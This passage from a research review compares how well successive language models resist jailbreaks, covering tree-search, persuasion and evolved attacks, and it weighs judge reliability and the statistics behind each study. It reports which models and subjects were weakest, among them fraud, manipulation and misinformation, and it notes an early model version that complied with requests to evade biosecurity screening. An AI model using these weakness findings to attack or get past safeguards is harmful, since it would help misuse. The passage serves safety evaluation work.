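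Persuasion gives a different result. Its success rate on Fable 5.1 was 18 times its rate on Fable 5. Fable 5.1 replied more often, but that explains only a factor of 1.3. The remaining factor of almost 14 comes from how often the replies were harmful. When Fable 5 answered a persuasive prompt, it very rarely gave harmful help, whereas Fable 5.1 did so nearly one time in ten.

The adjustment separates two kinds of protection that a single success rate combines. The unadjusted rate better measures what an attacker can obtain, since an empty reply gives the attacker nothing. The adjusted rate is better for judging whether the model has learned to handle a kind of attack. It also gives some warning of what might happen if the developer made the model reply more often, as developers do when users complain about unnecessary refusals.

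The study cannot show what Fable 5 would have written in the attempts it left unanswered. Those may have been the most obviously dangerous attempts, which would make the answered ones unusually mild. Each model also answered a different set of prompts, so the adjusted rates do not compare the models on the same prompts. And because the study included no harmless requests, it does not measure how much usefulness Fable 5 lost by leaving so many attempts unanswered.

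The cause of the empty replies is also unclear. Franco treats them as the model declining to engage, and notes that the tests did not simulate production safeguards such as output filters. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity uses, and a blocked request might have reached the tester as an empty reply. If so, some of the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 would come from the classifiers rather than safety training.

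### Whether the test explains the change

Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two models and used Qwen3.8-27B to write the attacks instead of the older Qwen3-32B. Panfilov and colleagues' work on the capability gap suggests that a better attack-writing model could raise success rates even against the same target.

The main reply in the paper is that a better attacker should help all attacks about equally. The discussion of limitations puts the adjusted gap between the two Fable models at exactly zero for tree search, but the paper's table gives 9.74% and 12.07%, a factor of 1.24. The argument is weaker but still holds, because the gap for persuasion is a factor of almost 14. However, a better attacker may help persuasion more than tree search, because tree search can discard a poor prompt and try others, while a persuasion attack depends on getting the first rewording right.

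The scoring also changed. In Fable 5.1's tree search, the attacker model did the first round of scoring itself, while a separate model did it in every other test. The judges confirmed 93.8% of the replies it flagged, compared with 59.9% for tree search on Fable 5, so the new scorer may have flagged only the clearest successes. The judges never saw unflagged replies and couldn't correct any omissions, so the true tree-search rate for Fable 5.1 may be higher than 8.75%. Franco's observation that persuasion works almost as well as tree search on Fable 5.1 therefore rests on results from two different scorers. Rerunning both attacks on Fable 5 with the newer attacker and scorer would settle most of these doubts.

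Changing how many judges must agree affects the models' ranking less than one might expect. The rates below combine tree search and persuasion.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model under every voting rule. Fable 5.1 is the least robust when at least three judges must agree, but when one or two votes are enough, Opus 4.8 is slightly less robust.

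The ratio between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 grows from 2.2 to 5.0 as the rule becomes stricter. Franco takes this as a sign that the ratio reflects harmful replies rather than errors by the judges. However, Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled only 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four judges labelled between 58% and 67% harmful. Requiring a fifth vote therefore mostly means requiring Gemini's, so the wider ratio at that last step could reflect how Gemini in particular classifies replies.

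Franco also read a random sample of Fable 5.1's replies to persuasion that all five judges had labelled harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational tone, then supplied the requested content. A test that looked only at the opening words would have counted these as refusals. No one has checked the labels by hand on a larger scale, so the exact rates are less certain than the differences between models.

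### One release, better and worse on the same subject

Breaking the results down by subject shows movements that the totals hide.

| Subject and attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety, tree search | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Child safety, persuasion | 2.9% | 0.1% | 4.6% |
| Cybersecurity, tree search | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Cybersecurity, persuasion | 7.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
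| Crime and fraud, tree search | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Crime and fraud, persuasion | 4.9% | 0.5% | 15.7% |

On child safety, Fable 5.1 resisted tree search better than Fable 5 did, but resisted persuasion less well. The changes nearly cancel out, as the two attacks together succeeded 77 times against Fable 5 and 75 times against Fable 5.1. A stronger attacker can't explain the improvement, although a stricter scorer could explain part of it. This is the clearest sign in the study that a new release can become more robust to one attack and less robust to another, even on the same subject.

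In cybersecurity, however, both attacks had success rates close to zero against both Fable models, even on subjects where Opus 4.8 had been very weak. Attacks on Opus 4.8 had succeeded in 26.7% of attempts to get help with phishing or ransomware and 21.9% of attempts to get help with exploit development. Classifiers may explain much of the improvement, because Anthropic has concentrated them on cybersecurity.

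Fable 5.1's weakest subjects include psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attempts succeeded, and white-collar crime, at 31.7%. Fable 5 did worst of the three models on misinformation, at 21.7%. Fable 5 is described as the most robust model on nine of the ten broad subjects, but the paper's detailed counts support only eight. On information and politics, the attacks succeeded 41 times against Fable 5 and 37 times against Opus 4.8.

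These results are compatible with Anthropic's assessment of Fable 5.1, which reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, because Anthropic asks whether anyone can get the most dangerous kinds of help, while Franco counts every harmful reply equally, including insults and bad financial advice. Anthropic also kept a wide safety margin on Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers because the model was more capable, though it tuned them to block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch. An operator who adopts a new version could find it well protected against misuse for serious cyberattacks but much easier to talk into helping with fraud.

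### Four generations of Gemma

Google's Gemma models have public weights, so researchers can run older and newer models on the same hardware without a company's filters. Mitra used MAP-Elites to evolve attacks against four Gemma models released between 2024 and 2026. Each search ran for 200 generations of 50 prompts and sorted the prompts into a grid of 288 cells by attack strategy, encoding and kind of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per model with different random seeds. The success rate is the share of prompts in the final grid that drew a harmful reply, averaged over the three runs, so it can't be compared directly with a rate per request.

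| Measure | Gemma 1 (7B) | Gemma 2 (9B) | Gemma 3 (12B) | Gemma 4 (31B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved attacks, harmful replies | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Evolved attacks, non-refusal rate | 59.4% | 45.5% | 68.7% | 33.9% |
| Plain requests, harmful replies | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |
| Evolved attacks on cybercrime | 70.4% | 47.2% | 83.3% | 1.9% |
| Evolved attacks on misinformation | 7.4% | 16.7% | 79.6% | 52.8% |

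Robustness did not improve steadily across Gemma generations. Gemma 3 was easier to break than the two older generations, and Gemma 4 was the hardest. Plain requests without an evolved attack show the same pattern, so Gemma 3 was more willing to give harmful answers in general, and the evolutionary search did not need to find a special weakness to produce it.

The recovery in Gemma 4 was also uneven. Attacks about cybercrime almost stopped working, while more than half of those about misinformation still succeeded. Comparing only the cybercrime results would therefore overstate how much Google improved the model's resistance between the two generations.

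### The correction from non-refusals to harmful replies

The study first appeared in June 2026, and a November revision changed how it measures success. The original version counted every reply that was not a refusal as a success. Many of those replies addressed the request without saying anything harmful, so Mitra now counts a reply only if the judge labels it both non-refusing and harmful. The old measure made the attacks look two to three times as successful as the new one does. On copyright, the success rate fell from 100% for every generation to between 15.7% and 34.3%.

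The correction matters even more for attack transfer. Mitra sent the archive of prompts evolved on each Gemma generation, unchanged, to the other three. Only 1.4% to 7.9% of the prompts drew harmful replies from another generation. Many more drew replies that were not refusals, with rates of 49% to 52% on Gemma 1, 44% to 46% on Gemma 3 and 14% to 18% on Gemma 4. The original measure counted these replies as successes, so it made old attacks seem to transfer far more often than they did.

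On the two newest generations, plain requests produced harmful replies more often than attacks evolved on other generations. On Gemma 3, plain requests succeeded 11.3% of the time and the transferred attacks 4.5% to 6.7%. On Gemma 4, plain requests succeeded 4.6% of the time and the transferred attacks 1.4% to 2.8%. The two did about equally well on Gemma 1, at 5.2% for plain requests and 4.7% to 7.9% for transferred attacks. The comparison is rough because the archives contain a different mix of subjects and many of their prompts are encoded, which may have stopped a model from understanding them. Still, evolved attacks seem to lose almost all of their advantage on a neighbouring generation.

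A new generation can therefore look safe against replayed old attacks even if it is no harder to attack with new ones. Attacks archived from other generations rarely worked on Gemma 3, yet a fresh search succeeded more often on Gemma 3 than on any other model. Old attacks also seldom worked on Gemma 4, but this is weak evidence of a general improvement because they seldom worked on the other generations either.

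### Three seeds and two judges that disagree

Three runs per model are too few to establish the differences statistically. Every run on Gemma 3 gave a success rate between 32.9% and 35.2%, above every run on Gemma 2 (9.7% to 30.6%) and on Gemma 4 (7.5% to 14.8%). A permutation test asks how often a separation this clean would arise if the labels were random. There are 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and two of them separate the high results completely from the low ones. The smallest possible p-value is therefore

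p = 2/20 = 0.10,

which misses the usual threshold of 0.05 however large the difference is. The original version had reported p-values of 0.030 and 0.032, which came from a software error. Mitra now describes the pattern as directional and makes no claim of significance.

For some subjects, the results also varied widely between runs. On cybercrime, attacks on Gemma 2 succeeded 11.1%, 80.6% and 50.0% of the time in the three runs. Many studies of search attacks report only one run, which in this case could have made Gemma 2 look either very safe or very unsafe.

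The judge is another source of doubt. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored every reply, and Mitra checked 52 high-scoring ones with a 70-billion-parameter version. The larger judge agreed with 34 of the smaller one's 46 harmful labels, or 74%. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two judges for the amount they would reach by chance. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance, then

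κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two judges' kappa on whether replies were harmful was only 0.15. The value is low partly because Mitra chose a sample in which nearly all the replies already had a harmful label, so two judges who labelled at random in the same proportions would often have agreed. A sample with more borderline and harmless replies would be a fairer test.

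The larger judge confirmed 18 of 21 harmful labels on cybercrime, the highest agreement of any category, and 5 of 10 on copyright, the lowest. The drop in successful cybercrime attacks from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 is therefore among the more reliable results. Most of the attacks that still succeed against Gemma 4 involve misinformation and copyright, where the labels are less reliable, so the true attack success rate could be lower than 12.3%.

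### Did adding vision weaken Gemma 3?

Gemma 3 was the first Gemma generation to accept images, and Mitra suggests that the change in architecture may have disrupted the internal representations of text that safety training relied on. If so, adding image input made the model more vulnerable to ordinary text. Schaeffer and colleagues had raised a related concern about training language models further on images.

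No experiment has tested the idea. Gemma 4 also accepts images and was the most robust of the four, so vision doesn't always make a model less safe. The timing fits other explanations equally well, including different training data, a change in the safety training itself, or a more capable model that gives fuller answers once it complies. The models also grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters over the four generations, which makes it harder to isolate any one cause. The best test would be to attack the same model before and after it learned to read images, but outsiders don't have those intermediate versions.

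Mitra used only text attacks, so Gemma 4's improvement may not extend to pictures of words or optimised noise. Those attacks would reach the model through its image encoder, which Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 did not have.

### What developers report from one version to the next

Developers can test models without the filters that interfere with outsiders' tests, and they know which attacks they used in training. In OpenAI's results, newer models generally improve but occasionally do worse than older ones.

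In December 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in two versions, one that reasons at length and one that answers immediately. On a set of known jailbreaks, OpenAI found that the reasoning version did better than its GPT-5.1 counterpart, but the instant version did worse than its own. Mistakes by the automated grader explained part of the decline, but OpenAI judged the rest to be a real regression on some requests about illicit activity.

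GPT-6 Astra is the strongest evidence of broad improvement. OpenAI reports that it resisted attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, both on the fixed set of biology, violence and cybersecurity jailbreaks and against attackers that adapt over several turns. The fixed set favours the newer model because attacker models wrote its prompts to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI acknowledges that it expects the older models to score low.

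The adaptive test is fairer evidence because its attackers supplied none of the training data and, according to OpenAI, were quite different from those who did. Astra's improvement against them suggests that its new training generalises beyond the attackers it was trained on. This is robustness transfer, but within a narrow range, because all the attackers wrote text. OpenAI also tested harmful requests that combine text with images and found Astra generally safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, apart from a statistically insignificant decline on hate. Those were direct requests without optimised noise or distortion, so they do not test resistance to perturbation attacks.

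Resistance to prompt injection rose at the same time. On 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan collected, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra. Astra had its safeguards switched on for this test.

The two cheaper models that followed in September did not improve equally against every attack. Bao (2026) reports in *OpenAI: GPT-6 shows stronger resistance to jailbreak attacks*, a Chinese news article on test results that OpenAI published in October, that GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both resisted multi-turn jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every number of attempts tested. On prompt injection, GPT-6 Sol scored 97.13% and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol in the Astra card. If OpenAI used the same version of the test both times, GPT-6 Luna was clearly stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol against multi-turn jailbreaks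 and slightly weaker against prompt injection. However, Luna is a smaller model than Sol, and its natural predecessor is GPT-5.6 Luna.

The next release was somewhat less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, nearly eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI had seen "regressions in jailbreak resistance" and responded by adjusting both new models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz considers the problem only partly fixed. Making a model refuse more can lower attack success rates without making it harder to deceive, much as silence lowered the success rate against Fable 5 under tree search.

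SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found a related problem before the release when it asked several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra for help with evading screening (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused, although GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. SecureBio reported this on October 30, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

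Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so someone testing the public product would not have noticed that the underlying model had changed. The requests were direct, so this was a lapse in ordinary refusal, not a jailbreak. The episode also shows that a developer can quickly repair a specific gap once a tester has found it. The repaired version refused every request in that one test, but SecureBio's result does not establish whether it would also refuse them after a search attack had rewritten them.
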